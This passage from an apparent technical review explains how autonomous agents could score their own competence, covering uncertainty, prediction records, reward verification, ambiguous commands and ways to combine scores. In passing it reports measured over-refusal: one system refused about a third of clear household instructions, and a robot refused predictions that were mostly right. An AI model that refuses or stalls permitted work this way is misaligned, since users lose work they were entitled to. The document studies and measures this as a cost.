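Their states can also be too detailed for counting. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) describes the state of a simulated drone with 17 numbers, including its position, speed, battery level and the wind, so the drone will practically never be in the same state twice. Errors also build up over a long forecast because the model bases each predicted step on the one before, so a network can be accurate one step ahead and badly wrong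 after sixty. Israelsen and colleagues consider goodness-of-fit tests for such models an open problem.

A year earlier, the same three researchers had trained a neural network for self-assessment that forecast a robot's whole trajectory from its starting state and its actions (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022, *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*). They used repeated forecasts to produce statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The network represented only *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that more training data cannot remove, which can come from gusts of wind, noisy measurements or conditions the agent cannot observe. They left *epistemic* uncertainty, the ignorance that more data could reduce, for later work.

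The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If the truck gives even odds on which way the gang will turn, based on months of observation, the dispatcher has to accept the risk or cancel. If the odds are a guess, watching the gang for a few nights could improve the model. The model-validity score should be lower only in the second case.

The 2023 paper separates the two with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree where they had little. If $y$ is what really happened, $\hat{y}_m$ is the forecast of one network and $\bar{y}$ is the average forecast, then

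$$\underbrace{y-\bar{y}}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{(y-\hat{y}_m)}_{\text{aleatoric part}} + \underbrace{(\hat{y}_m-\bar{y})}_{\text{epistemic part}}$$

Suppose three networks predict that a vehicle will travel 7, 8 and 9 km, and it travels 10. The average forecast is 8, so the total error is 2 km. For the network that predicted 9, the formula assigns 1 km to noise and 1 km to ignorance. For the one that predicted 7, it assigns 3 km to noise and −1 km to ignorance. One case therefore cannot show how noisy the world is. Acharya and colleagues trained another network on many such differences, picking a member of the ensemble at random each time. This is meant to avoid double counting, in which a single network learns some of its own ignorance as noise.

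The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that pushes a ball and on a simulated drone whose varying payload was not given to the model. In both tests, the method's forecasts matched the spread of actual trajectories more closely than those of two simpler models, and the match was about as close when the researchers cut the training data. The method also predicted success more accurately.

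An ensemble helps somewhat with the problem of the first delivery. Its networks can make forecasts for a new road network before the truck has driven there, and strong disagreement among them would be a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if every network learned from sightings made before the gang bought faster motorcycles, they would all make the same mistake, and the formula would count their shared error as noise.

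### Keeping a record of predictions

Recent work on robots with learned models also looks for better evidence than the model's own confidence. In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that ensembles can miss errors that build up over a long forecast, and that a model's internal uncertainty is only weakly related to the risk of failing the task. They mention alternatives such as separate networks that check each forecast, and error margins that adjust as observations arrive. Their system adds a long-term record of which predictions came true, much as meteorologists keep for weather forecasts. They list factored self-confidence among its predecessors.

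Whenever the robot relies on a prediction, the software saves it with a fixed rule for what will count as correct. Once the robot can observe the outcome, the software marks the prediction right or wrong and files the result by operating conditions, region and how far ahead the prediction was. Before the robot relies on a similar prediction, the software estimates the chance that the new one is right, normally by combining this record with signals from the model. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot plans less far ahead or takes another look. If a narrow category contains fewer than 25 results, the software uses results from a broader one. If there is no adequate record, the history part of the estimate starts from a neutral 0.5.

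The rule for counting a prediction as correct has to allow for noise. When the robot arm pushed objects, random contact effects moved them by about 3.4 cm, so a tolerance of 2.5 cm would have marked about half of an accurate model's predictions as wrong. The system also discards results when an error in sensing or in the robot's estimate of its own position could explain the mismatch.

To test whether the refusals made sense, Li and colleagues had the robot act on a random share of the predictions it would have refused. In a navigation simulation under ordinary conditions, with the two stricter of three thresholds, 31–34% of these predictions were wrong, compared with 17–21% of those the system allowed. The predictions refused on the basis of the record were therefore riskier, although about two-thirds of them were right.

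The researchers also checked that the benefit didn't come just from refusing more often. When they held the number of refusals equal, erasing the record after every navigation run raised the failure rate among used predictions by 2.7 percentage points, but the robot reached its goal 7 percentage points more often. In a simulation of the arm, refusing at random at the same rate raised the failure rate by 4.8 percentage points.

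A long record can also make the system slow to react. In one trial with a real arm, all 52 earlier predictions about pushing a cylinder had been right. The next was also right, but the 12 after it were wrong. The success rate fell below the threshold of 0.816 only after the twelfth failure, when it reached 53 out of 65, or 0.815, and one action was left in the trial. Even if the model were normally wrong 5% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row would be only 1 in 8,000. A check for sudden change, such as a surprise index over the last few predictions, would have detected the problem much earlier.

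In the main trials on the real arm, the robot with the record completed 18 of 21 tasks, while one that trusted every prediction completed 20 of 21 and was faster on average. This was partly because the probing movement that replaced a refused action sometimes stopped short of the object. After the researchers lengthened that movement, the robot with the record completed all 11 remaining tasks. The trials are too few to rank the two approaches, but they show that a good estimate of model validity helps only if the robot has a better action to take when the estimate is low.

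The most useful idea for FaMSeC is probably the score itself, which is the share of a model's predictions that come true under comparable conditions, judged by a tolerance set in advance. Its main limitation is that it covers only predictions the robot acted on. In a drone simulation, Li and colleagues found that the predictions the drone didn't act on were wrong more often than those it did act on, by about 10 percentage points for the weakest model. Similarly, a truck that always avoids the bridge would never test its model of the bridge.

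## How could an agent score its reading of the command and its past record?

Command interpretation and past performance are the two factors furthest from having a formula. Command interpretation is hard to score because only the user knows what they meant, and past performance is hard to score because the evidence may come from other tasks or other trucks. Israelsen and colleagues explain what each score would have to capture, and other researchers have built some of the components.

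### Correctness and coverage

Command interpretation has two parts. *Correctness* is whether the rewards rank actions and situations as the user would. *Coverage* is whether the states, actions and other parts of the MDP include everything about the task that matters to the user, and nothing superfluous.

A specification can have good coverage and fail on correctness. If the dispatcher cares only about when the truck arrives and whether the gang catches it, the truck's model covers both. But under the nominal rewards, a capture after two steps scores higher than a safe arrival after thirty. An engineer can fix this by raising the capture penalty from 1,000 to 4,000, so that every safe arrival within 50 steps earns more than any capture.

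Suppose the dispatcher also wants the truck to stay off the street by the school when children are leaving. The truck's states record its position and the gang's, but not the time of day, so a trip down that street earns the same reward at noon as at half past three. Changing the penalties can't fix this, because a penalty on the street would apply at noon as well. The rewards may still rank journeys perfectly by speed and safety, so the specification can be correct in everything it can express and still have inadequate coverage. It can also lack an action the dispatcher expects, such as phoning the shop when the truck is running late, which is not one of the truck's five actions.

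Both parts compare the MDP with the user's understanding of the task, which can be wrong. If the dispatcher thinks the gang rides slowly, a model with the gang's true speed matches the world but not the dispatcher's beliefs. Israelsen and colleagues include the task's dynamics in the comparison for command interpretation, so correcting the model could raise the model validity score and lower the command interpretation score. In that case, the truck should keep its model and someone should tell the dispatcher the gang's true speed.

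### Testing correctness

Israelsen and colleagues suggest adapting inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make someone's behavior optimal. If the dispatcher used to drive the route, the software could infer from those trips how much delay they accepted to avoid the gang, and compare the result with its own rewards. However, many different rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every action equally good.

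Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, avoid part of this difficulty by testing an agent instead of reconstructing its rewards. They compare their method to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions show whether the agent would act well by the user's standards. An agent's policy $\pi'$ is aligned to within $\epsilon$ if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

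Here $R$ is the user's reward, $V^*_R$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve, and $V^{\pi'}_R$ is the expected reward of the agent's policy. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the agent's behavior is optimal for the user.

The method assumes that the user's rewards and the agent's are both weighted sums of the same features. For the truck, these could be the number of steps, whether the gang catches it and whether it arrives. Each question presents two journeys, and the agent must prefer the one the user prefers. If the user prefers journey A to journey B, the agent's weights $\mathbf{w}'$ must satisfy

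$$\mathbf{w}' \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) > 0$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features of a journey. Take the safe arrival after thirty steps as A and the capture after two steps as B. Journey A has 28 more steps, one capture fewer and one arrival more. Ignoring discounting, the truck's nominal weights give $-2800 + 1000 + 1000 = -800$. The result is negative, so the truck fails.

Such tests can be short because many questions are redundant. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary squares and water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions to verify any agent that maximizes its own rewards. They then tried the method in a driving simulation, first with a computer program in place of the human user. The best tests classified every set of rewards correctly, and one used only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right only 72% of the time, and a dispatcher's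 answers would presumably be no more consistent than those of the people in the pilot.

The guarantee also depends on what the tester can ask. If the agent reveals only which action it would take, an exact guarantee is impossible, because the agent might choose differently the next time it reaches the same state. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment and read the agent's entire policy needs only two environments. The result then holds for every task with the same states and user rewards, even if the transitions differ. For the truck, the result would still hold if new roads connected the same intersections, but it would not carry over to a new town.

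A simple correctness score could be the share of such questions on which the truck agrees with the dispatcher. Mistakes would need to be weighted by severity, however, since preferring a capture to a delay is much worse than preferring an eight-step route to an equally safe seven-step one.

### Why coverage has no measure

Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. If the truck has no feature for the school at closing time, its test covers only steps, captures and arrivals, and the truck can answer every question correctly. A measure computed only from the MDP can't detect the missing feature either. The alternative is to compare the MDP with a complete list of what the user cares about. Few users could write one. The dispatcher, for example, may not think of the school until the truck drives past it.

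Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage, but they describe how a good measure should behave. It should rise when someone adds a relevant state and fall when someone removes one. It should also give the same score to any two MDPs that describe the task equally well, such as one that numbers the intersections and one that uses map coordinates. Counting states would therefore not work.

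They also distinguish between what an MDP could express and what it does express. A model without the time of day cannot represent the dispatcher's wish about the school, whatever its rewards. A model that includes the time could represent the wish, but doesn't if it has no penalty for using the school street at half past three.

They suggest that future work could use language models to interview users about their goals, and neural networks to measure how far a candidate model is from an acceptable one. The interviews seem more practical, because measuring that distance requires already having an acceptable model, and for a new task it is unclear whether one is available.

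A user's corrections provide some indirect evidence of whether an agent has read the command correctly. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate how well the objectives it could represent explained a person's correction. The robot learned less from corrections that were poorly explained, which greatly reduced how often it learned the wrong thing from them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extended the idea to demonstrations. Its experiments with a robot arm showed that such estimates help a robot detect when it cannot explain what a person is doing.

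In the delivery example, the dispatcher might send the truck around the school every afternoon. If the gang is nowhere near, no weighting of steps, captures and arrivals can justify the detour, so the software could infer that a feature is missing, but not which one.

This evidence can easily mislead. If the set of possible rewards is rich enough, some reward, such as one that penalizes left turns, will explain almost any small number of corrections. The 2020 paper calls this a fundamental problem and concludes that a robot needs more, and more varied, data to detect what it is missing. Its method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people give corrections. A dispatcher who never intervenes provides no evidence either way, so an absence of puzzling corrections doesn't show that coverage is good.

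### Ambiguous instructions

Israelsen and colleagues also want the score to reflect how sure the software is that it has mapped the user's words to the right rewards. Many robots now take instructions through a language model, and several papers from 2026 address this problem. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings, while a vague one has no sharp boundary. In "get these to the shop quickly", "the shop" is ambiguous if the bakery has two shops, and "quickly" is vague. A robot can also be uncertain about a clear command, for example if it cannot see the toy car it is supposed to pick up.

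*PARAssist* (2026) notes that service robots have mostly handled unclear commands by asking which object, place or kind of help the person means. KnowNo, a 2023 method that many later papers build on, computes a set of plausible actions and asks for help if the set contains more than one. In *CIRRA* (2026), a language model checks whether each part of a request corresponds to a single skill and a single place. If not, the robot offers a short list of readings that it could carry out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a language model to score each possible behavior between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the instruction.

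Other work tries to improve the questions or ask fewer of them. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) chooses questions that narrow down the options quickly and are easy for people to answer. The robot in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) gathers new visual evidence that may help clarify what the person meant.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) comes closest to a command-interpretation score by estimating the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model, fitted to 432 labeled household instructions, then combines these outputs into calibrated probabilities. The ratings are necessary because the ten classifications were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions,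 depending on the language model, so their agreement alone provides little information.

The robot then executes the instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. In Derner's table, the penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 20 for executing an unsafe one. If an instruction is 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be ambiguous, the expected penalty is 1 for executing it and 0.8 for asking, so the robot asks. If it is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be ambiguous, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 0.9, so the robot executes it.

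Derner tested the decisions on written instructions, without physical robots. On new household instructions, the system's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler ways of using the same language models. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, but it executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for a model that chose for itself. Derner also applied the system without refitting to two other robot settings and a smart-home benchmark. Its cost there was significantly lower in 19 of 36 comparisons and never significantly higher.

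A high probability that an instruction is clear would be useful in a command-interpretation score, but it covers only the step from words to meaning. Even if the dispatcher's order has only one sensible reading, the truck's rewards may still rank an early capture above a late arrival. The "infeasible" category catches some gaps in coverage. For example, if the dispatcher says "phone the shop if you're late", the system can detect that the truck has no way to do so. But the category can't reveal a concern the dispatcher never mentions, such as the one about the school.

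### What real attempts add

A record of the truck's past performance can show that its forecasts are wrong even if nobody knows what its model left out. The gang might save fuel by giving up each chase early or by waiting in ambush. The model includes neither strategy, so its simulations give the same forecast in both cases. The truck's real results would be better than the forecast if the gang gave up early, and worse if it set ambushes.

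The evidence can arrive before, during or after a delivery. A bread van's losses on Monday could lower the truck's score before it sets out on Tuesday.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that past performance could sometimes override solver quality and model validity, because those scores depend more on the model's predictions, but they don't say when. Suppose the model predicts that the gang will catch one truck in ten, but the gang has caught the last five trucks on this network. If the model were right and the runs were independent, the chance of five captures in a row would be 1 in 100,000, so a dispatcher should believe the record. A single capture would be a weak reason to override the other scores, since the model predicts one in every ten runs.

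They also propose training a model to predict the past-performance score from the other factors. The model would use the gaps between those factors' expected values and the values the agent computes during a task. This might help a truck with few attempts of its own, but nobody has tested it for FaMSeC.

### From a record to a number

A simple calculation shows what a past-performance score could look like. It isn't part of the published framework. Before seeing any attempts, treat every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Then count each past attempt with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, according to how relevant it is. With $s_i = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimated chance of success is

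$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum w_i s_i}{2 + \sum w_i}$$

If a truck succeeded in 7 of 10 similar tasks, its estimated chance of success is 8/12, or 0.67, when each task counts as a full trial, and 4.5/7, or 0.64, when each counts as half a trial.

| Record | Weight of each attempt | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | – | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
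| 7 successes in 10 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 1 success in 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 success in 10 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The calculation distinguishes an untested truck from a bad one. On a scale from −1 to +1, the truck with no attempts scores 0, and the one with a single success in ten attempts scores −0.67. Both scores match what the developers expected in 2018. The word "lower" in the 2025 table of expected scores doesn't make this distinction.

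Giving less relevant evidence a lower weight moves the estimate towards 0.5 and widens the uncertainty, so discounting a bad record raises the estimate slightly. Direct evidence counts in full. The truck with 7 successes in 10 trials, each counted as half a trial, has an estimate of 0.64. If it then fails twice on the network in question, the estimate falls to 0.50.

But the formula ignores the order of the results, which matters. If the truck's seven successes all came before the gang changed its strategy and its three failures came after, 0.67 is much too high. Using only the last three attempts gives 0.20. Li and colleagues' record of predictions was slow to change for the same reason. An agent could give old attempts less weight, but if it discounts them too quickly, it will have little evidence left when conditions are stable.

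The record may also be a biased sample. If dispatchers send the truck out only when the risk looks low, it will build a good record on easy deliveries, which is weak evidence of how it would do on hard ones. If the same delivery logs are also used in the goodness-of-fit test for model validity, any combined report has to avoid counting them twice.

Someone also has to decide what the log should count as a success. *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful precedent, a text file that describes a robot's body, sensors and software functions, and lists what remains unknown. For each function, the file separates the sign that the robot's software accepted a command from the physical result, though it doesn't record success rates. For example, a success report from the gripper shows only that its fingers moved as instructed. The robot has no sensor that could confirm it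 is still holding the object, so the file lists that as unknown. Similarly, the entry "arrived" in the truck's log would show that the truck reached the right intersection, but not that the shop got its doughnuts.

### Which tasks are similar enough

The weight of one half in the example is arbitrary, and FaMSeC has no method for choosing a better one. Comparing task descriptions would not be enough. The developers tested search depth on a small network and a large one, and a delivery on either would have the same description. But a search deep enough for the small network did badly on the large one, so a truck's record on one would be a poor guide to the other.

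Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* when they had to pair 16 household tasks for a study. They tried using language models and comparing the task descriptions numerically with language embeddings. The most consistent results came from three people who independently judged which tasks required similar skills, then discussed their disagreements. This works for 16 tasks, but a delivery company couldn't do it for every new job.

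Their study also tested whether reports of success on similar tasks help people. Of 112 recruits, 101 provided usable data. Each saw a robot's task with different combinations of information, then a video of the attempt. Afterwards, 84% rated the success rate on a similar task as useful, and 79% said the same of the robot's estimate for the task itself. But only the estimate significantly improved their predictions of whether the robot would succeed. Participants who had it were still right just 61.9% of the time.

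The comparison favored the estimates because the researchers presented each task's real success rate as the robot's own estimate. A real agent's estimate could be wrong. The most similar task may also not have been very similar, since there were only 16 to choose from. Nineteen participants said their use of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, and one would have ignored results from a task that was too different.

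Descriptions of earlier failures may help fill this gap. In the study, 71% of participants found it useful to know how the robot had failed at a similar task. A dispatcher learns more from reading that the gang ambushed four of ten vans at the bridge than from seeing a 60% success rate, because the dispatcher can check whether the new route crosses the bridge.

Experience can also be relevant to one part of a task and not another. Guarino and colleagues had an AI agent write a program that made a simulated robot put a drink can on a sofa. The agent finished in 50 minutes with the self-description file, but without it had not managed a successful grasp after 110 minutes. The agent that had the file then adapted its program to move a cube across a table, reusing checks added after earlier failures. It needed only 3 queries about the robot's software, down from 14, but the task took 94 minutes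 because the new shape and position required new plans for grasping and placing. Each task was run only once, in simulation, but the results suggest that what an agent learns about its own robot can carry over to a new task even when much of its other experience doesn't.

### Learning from a supervisor

Competence-aware systems use a different kind of record, a human supervisor's reactions. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues introduced the approach in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) and published a journal article on it in 2023. Their agent can act at several levels of autonomy. The truck might ask for approval before each turn, drive while the dispatcher watches, or drive alone.

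The formal model in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) extends an ordinary planning model so that each state includes the current level of autonomy and each action includes the level at which the agent will perform it. A separate profile lists which levels the agent may use in each situation. The planner looks for the most efficient policy within those limits, taking into account how the human is likely to respond. For example, the truck learns that it doesn't need to ask before turning left by the market if the dispatcher always approves, but it keeps asking at the bridge if the dispatcher often overrules it there.

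In simulations of a campus delivery robot and a self-driving car, the agents quickly learned the right level of autonomy for almost all situations. Basich and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent eventually learns its true competence, whatever it first expected of the human.

This gives a much more detailed record than an overall success rate, because the agent learns separately about each kind of situation. Israelsen and colleagues note that the approach aims to improve an agent's performance on one problem, while FaMSeC aims to report competence across many possible tasks. Approvals collected in one town would give a dispatcher little help in deciding whether to send the truck to a new one. The record also consists of a person's judgments, which can differ from actual results. If the dispatcher wrongly believes that the bridge is dangerous, the truck will learn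 to rate itself as not competent to cross it alone.

The supervisor's reactions can also provide evidence about coverage. Basich and colleagues initially left the search for missing features to future work. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* then used human feedback to find such features and add them to the agent's states. For example, the dispatcher's objections near the school would seem inconsistent until the model included the time of day.

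## How do the five factors combine into one report?

FaMSeC has no settled way to merge its five scores. Israelsen and colleagues reserve a symbol, $I_F$, for a summary score, but call it "largely notional". In 2018, they imagined a total that runs from −1, where some part of the task is completely beyond the agent, to +1, where every part is well within its abilities. Israelsen and Ahmed later described such a total as a shorthand signal that users could break down when they want to know more. In the 2025 article, Israelsen and colleagues suggest two simple options, reporting all five scores side by side or reporting only the worst. They add that the best choice depends heavily on the task and on what the summary is for.

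### Which scores depend on which

A summary is hard to design because some scores affect how far a dispatcher can rely on others. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the expected-outcome score can be trusted only if solver quality is good, but a low expected outcome is no reason to doubt the solver-quality score. Both scores depend on model validity, because the agent computes them by simulating deliveries on its model. Command interpretation comes before all of these, because if the truck has misread the order, its expected-outcome and solver-quality scores both measure success at the wrong job.

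The developers demonstrated this with the easiest of their three road networks, which has several escape routes and several paths to the goal. With a finished policy, the truck's expected-outcome score there was positive. They then kept the roads, the gang and the standard the same, but simulated the truck with a policy from a solver that had stopped before its calculations settled. Every simulated total was below zero, so the score fell to −1.

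This can happen with value iteration. If the solver begins by valuing every state at zero, each sweep carries information about the goal one step further. After three sweeps, the value of a state six steps away doesn't yet reflect the goal, so a truck that starts there may wander or wait until the step penalties use up its reward.

The score of −1 is a correct forecast for the unfinished policy, but a road network where no policy can do well gives the same score. The dispatcher needs to know whether the low score comes from the policy or the network. Suppose a finished policy on the easy network would average +400 and the unfinished one averages −1500, each with a standard deviation of 500, and the training rewards span 4,000 points. The unfinished policy's solver quality is then about 0.08.

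| Situation | Expected outcome | Solver quality | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless network, finished policy | −1 | About 1 | Cancel |
| Easy network, unfinished policy | −1 | About 0.1 | Give the solver more time |

Israelsen and colleagues conclude that an agent should report at least these two scores together. The comparison works only if the surrogate model can distinguish easy networks from hard ones.

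Trusting the forecast can be a mistake for two reasons. If the solver is poor but the model is right, the forecast is accurate for the truck's current policy but doesn't measure how hard the job is. A truck with a poor solver and a score of −1 should stay in the depot until it has a better policy. If the model is wrong, the forecast is also wrong, so a truck with a score of +1 may still fail on the road.

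Israelsen and colleagues see this order of dependence as a built-in check, because a low score early in the process can be a reason to doubt a high score later. They admit that the protection is limited, since the agent uses its own version of the task to produce most of the data for all the scores.

### Averages and worst cases

An average ignores the order of dependence and lets strengths in some factors hide a failure in another. If four factors score 0.9 and one scores −1, the average is

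$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 - 1}{5} = 0.52$$

A truck that scores 0.52 on every factor has the same average but no outright failure. Weighting the factors doesn't solve the problem. The failed factor would need more than 47% of the total weight to pull the average below zero in this example, and at most two of the five factors could have that much. Yet Israelsen and colleagues observe that a shortfall in any one factor can dominate the agent's competence, even when the others look good.

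The worst-case rule would report −1 in this example. But it can compare the scores only if they share a scale, and they currently don't. Expected outcome runs from −1 to +1 and solver quality from 0 to 2. Without conversion, the rule would rank a favorable outcome score of 0.3 as worse than a poor solver score of 0.4.

Subtracting 1 from solver quality, the obvious conversion, creates a new problem. An agent that matches its trusted solver has a solver quality of 1, which becomes 0. The worst-case report for a truck that matches an optimal trusted solver would therefore be 0, even if the truck had a perfect understanding of the order, an accurate model, an excellent record and a forecast of certain success. Engineers could raise the report only by comparing the truck with a worse solver.

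A better conversion would give an agent that matches its reference the top score of +1. It would map solver quality from the range 0 to 1 linearly onto the scale from −1 to +1, and count anything above 1 as 1. A solver quality of 0.87 would become 0.74. This would remove the cap, though a truck that matches a bad reference would also score +1. When a task is small enough for the agent to compute the optimal policy, Israelsen and colleagues would leave solver quality out.

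Other factors have the same problem, because the middle of each scale means something different:

| Score | Middle of the scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 0 | The average result equals the minimum acceptable result |
| Solver quality | 1 | The candidate matches the trusted solver |
| Past performance, as expected in 2018 | 0 | The agent has no record |
| Model validity, if measured by the surprise index | 0.5 | The average for one variable when the model is exactly right |

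Under the worst-case rule, a new truck could never report more than 0 before its first delivery, however good its software was. Rescaling the surprise index to run from −1 to +1 would also keep the report near 0 much of the time, even with an exactly correct model. Anyone applying the rule must therefore first decide which value of each score counts as adequate.

The rule is also sensitive to errors in the individual scores. If each of the five scores has an independent 10% chance of being far too low, at least one will be far too low 41% of the time. The lowest number doesn't show whether one factor has failed or all five have. A report could at least name the lowest-scoring factor, so the dispatcher knows whether to wait for the solver or correct the map.

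Israelsen and colleagues mention that a summary could instead account for the one-way dependence, but they don't work out a method. The agent could check the factors in the order of the decision process. If command interpretation, model validity and solver quality all pass their thresholds, it would report its expected outcome. Otherwise, it would report the earliest failure and mark the forecast as provisional. For the unfinished policy, the agent would then give a warning about the solver instead of an unexplained −1.

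The robot that Conlon and colleagues simulated in 2023 already works somewhat like this, because its surprise index controls when it updates its expected-outcome score. Their approach doesn't need to average the two or put them on the same scale.

### Multiplying the factors

Israelsen and colleagues use "factor" loosely, to mean one of several influences on competence, so "factorized" doesn't mean that the scores are multiplied to give a total. Multiplying them wouldn't work anyway, because two bad scores of −0.9 would give +0.81.

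Probabilities can be multiplied, however. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the truck has understood the command well enough. If it has, there is a 0.9 chance that its model is good enough, and if both are good enough, there is a 0.9 chance that its solver is too. If all three are good enough, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.8. The chance that all this goes right is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$$

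This calculation doesn't assume that the factors are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier ones into account. But 0.58 is only a lower bound on the chance of success, since a flawed agent may still succeed. The truck might have the wrong speed for the gang and never meet it. At least one of the three components is inadequate with probability 0.27. If $q$ is the chance of success in that case,

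$$P(\text{success}) \approx 0.58 + 0.27q$$

If half of the flawed deliveries succeed anyway, the total is 0.72. Depending on $q$, it could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.85.

Engineers are more likely to have a separate estimate for each component, such as a 90% chance that the model is adequate, whether or not the other components are. Multiplying these estimates is valid only if the components fail independently. With three components at 90% each, the product is 73%, but the actual chance that all three are adequate could be anywhere from 70%, if no two ever fail on the same delivery, to 90%, if they always fail together. The product is therefore too pessimistic when failures share a cause. For example, an out-of-date map could make the model wrong and also cause the software to misread "the shop on the corner".

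On this view, the worst-case rule is optimistic, because a process with several steps that could each fail is less reliable than its weakest step. In the original example, the lowest of the four probabilities is 0.8, but the chance that everything goes right is 0.58.

A product of probabilities also leaves out the design margin. It requires someone to set a threshold for an adequate model, and a model just above that threshold counts the same as an excellent one. The product is therefore more useful alongside the expected-outcome score than as a replacement for it.

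### Counting the same evidence twice

Past performance doesn't fit into the product because it isn't another step in the process. A truck's record of real attempts already reflects how well it interpreted its orders, how accurate its model was and how well it planned.

Suppose the other four factors imply a 58% chance of success, and the truck has succeeded on 6 of 10 similar deliveries. That 60% success rate is close to the forecast, so the estimate should barely change. Multiplying the two figures would wrongly lower it to 35%, because that calculates the chance of succeeding twice.

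It makes more sense to use the record to correct the forecast. If the forecast counts for as much as ten deliveries, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{5.8 + 6}{10 + 10} = 0.59$$

With one success in ten, it would be 0.34, almost the same as the wrongly multiplied figure for the truck with six successes. The weight of ten deliveries is arbitrary, and should be larger when the model has been well tested and smaller when it is largely guesswork.

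Averages can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the gang catches the truck after moving faster than the model allows. The logs lower model validity because the move was unexpected, and they lower past performance because the delivery failed. If an engineer then corrects the gang's speed in the model, expected outcome falls as well. If each of these three scores drops by 0.5, that one capture lowers the average of the five by 0.3.

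This can continue after someone fixes the problem. If the truck failed in the past because its solver had too little time, a faster processor will raise solver quality at once, but the old failures will still keep the past-performance score low. Under the worst-case rule, that score could determine the whole report for months. The log would need to record which model and solver the truck used on each delivery so that the software can give less weight to results from an old configuration.

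### Combining confidences with guarantees

Researchers who verify safety-critical systems have a more developed theory of combining confidences. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a formal proof that a neural-network controller keeps a system safe under certain assumptions. While the system runs, a separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. The software then combines these estimates into one confidence that the proof still applies.

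The method depends on calibrated monitors. When a calibrated monitor reports 0.8, its assumption holds 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor with recorded data before combining them. FaMSeC's scores can't be interpreted this way, so its developers would need to make a similar adjustment before using the theory.

For two monitors $M_1$ and $M_2$, whose outputs are wrong by at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, the average calibration error of the product is at most

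$$\max\left[4e_1e_2,\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\right]$$

If both errors are 0.05 and both monitors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14. For a weighted average, the corresponding bound is at least 0.5 for any choice of weights and about 0.6 here with equal weights, so it guarantees very little.

The product also limits overconfidence. It is never higher than either monitor's output, so a high product means that both outputs are high. If the product is 0.9 and each monitor is wrong by at most 0.05, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least $0.85^2$, or about 0.72. An average lacks this guarantee because it can be 0.5 when one monitor outputs 1 and the other correctly outputs 0, even though the assumptions cannot both hold.

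These results require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, and Ruchkin and colleagues proved them only for two monitors. They call extending them to three or more monitors mathematically challenging. FaMSeC has five scores that depend on one another, so the guarantees don't apply to it.

The researchers tested five ways of combining two monitors on two simulated systems. One was an underpowered car that counted as safe if it reached the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would stick. The table gives the average calibration error of each method's safety predictions, where lower is better:

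| Method | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Product squared | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The product did better than the average on both systems, as the theory suggested. It also separated safe cases from unsafe ones better than either monitor did alone. But when Ruchkin and colleagues made the monitors deliberately cautious, the average did better, with errors of 0.17 and 0.12 compared with 0.22 and 0.31 for the product. Multiplying two cautious estimates gives an even more cautious one, which is safer but less accurate.

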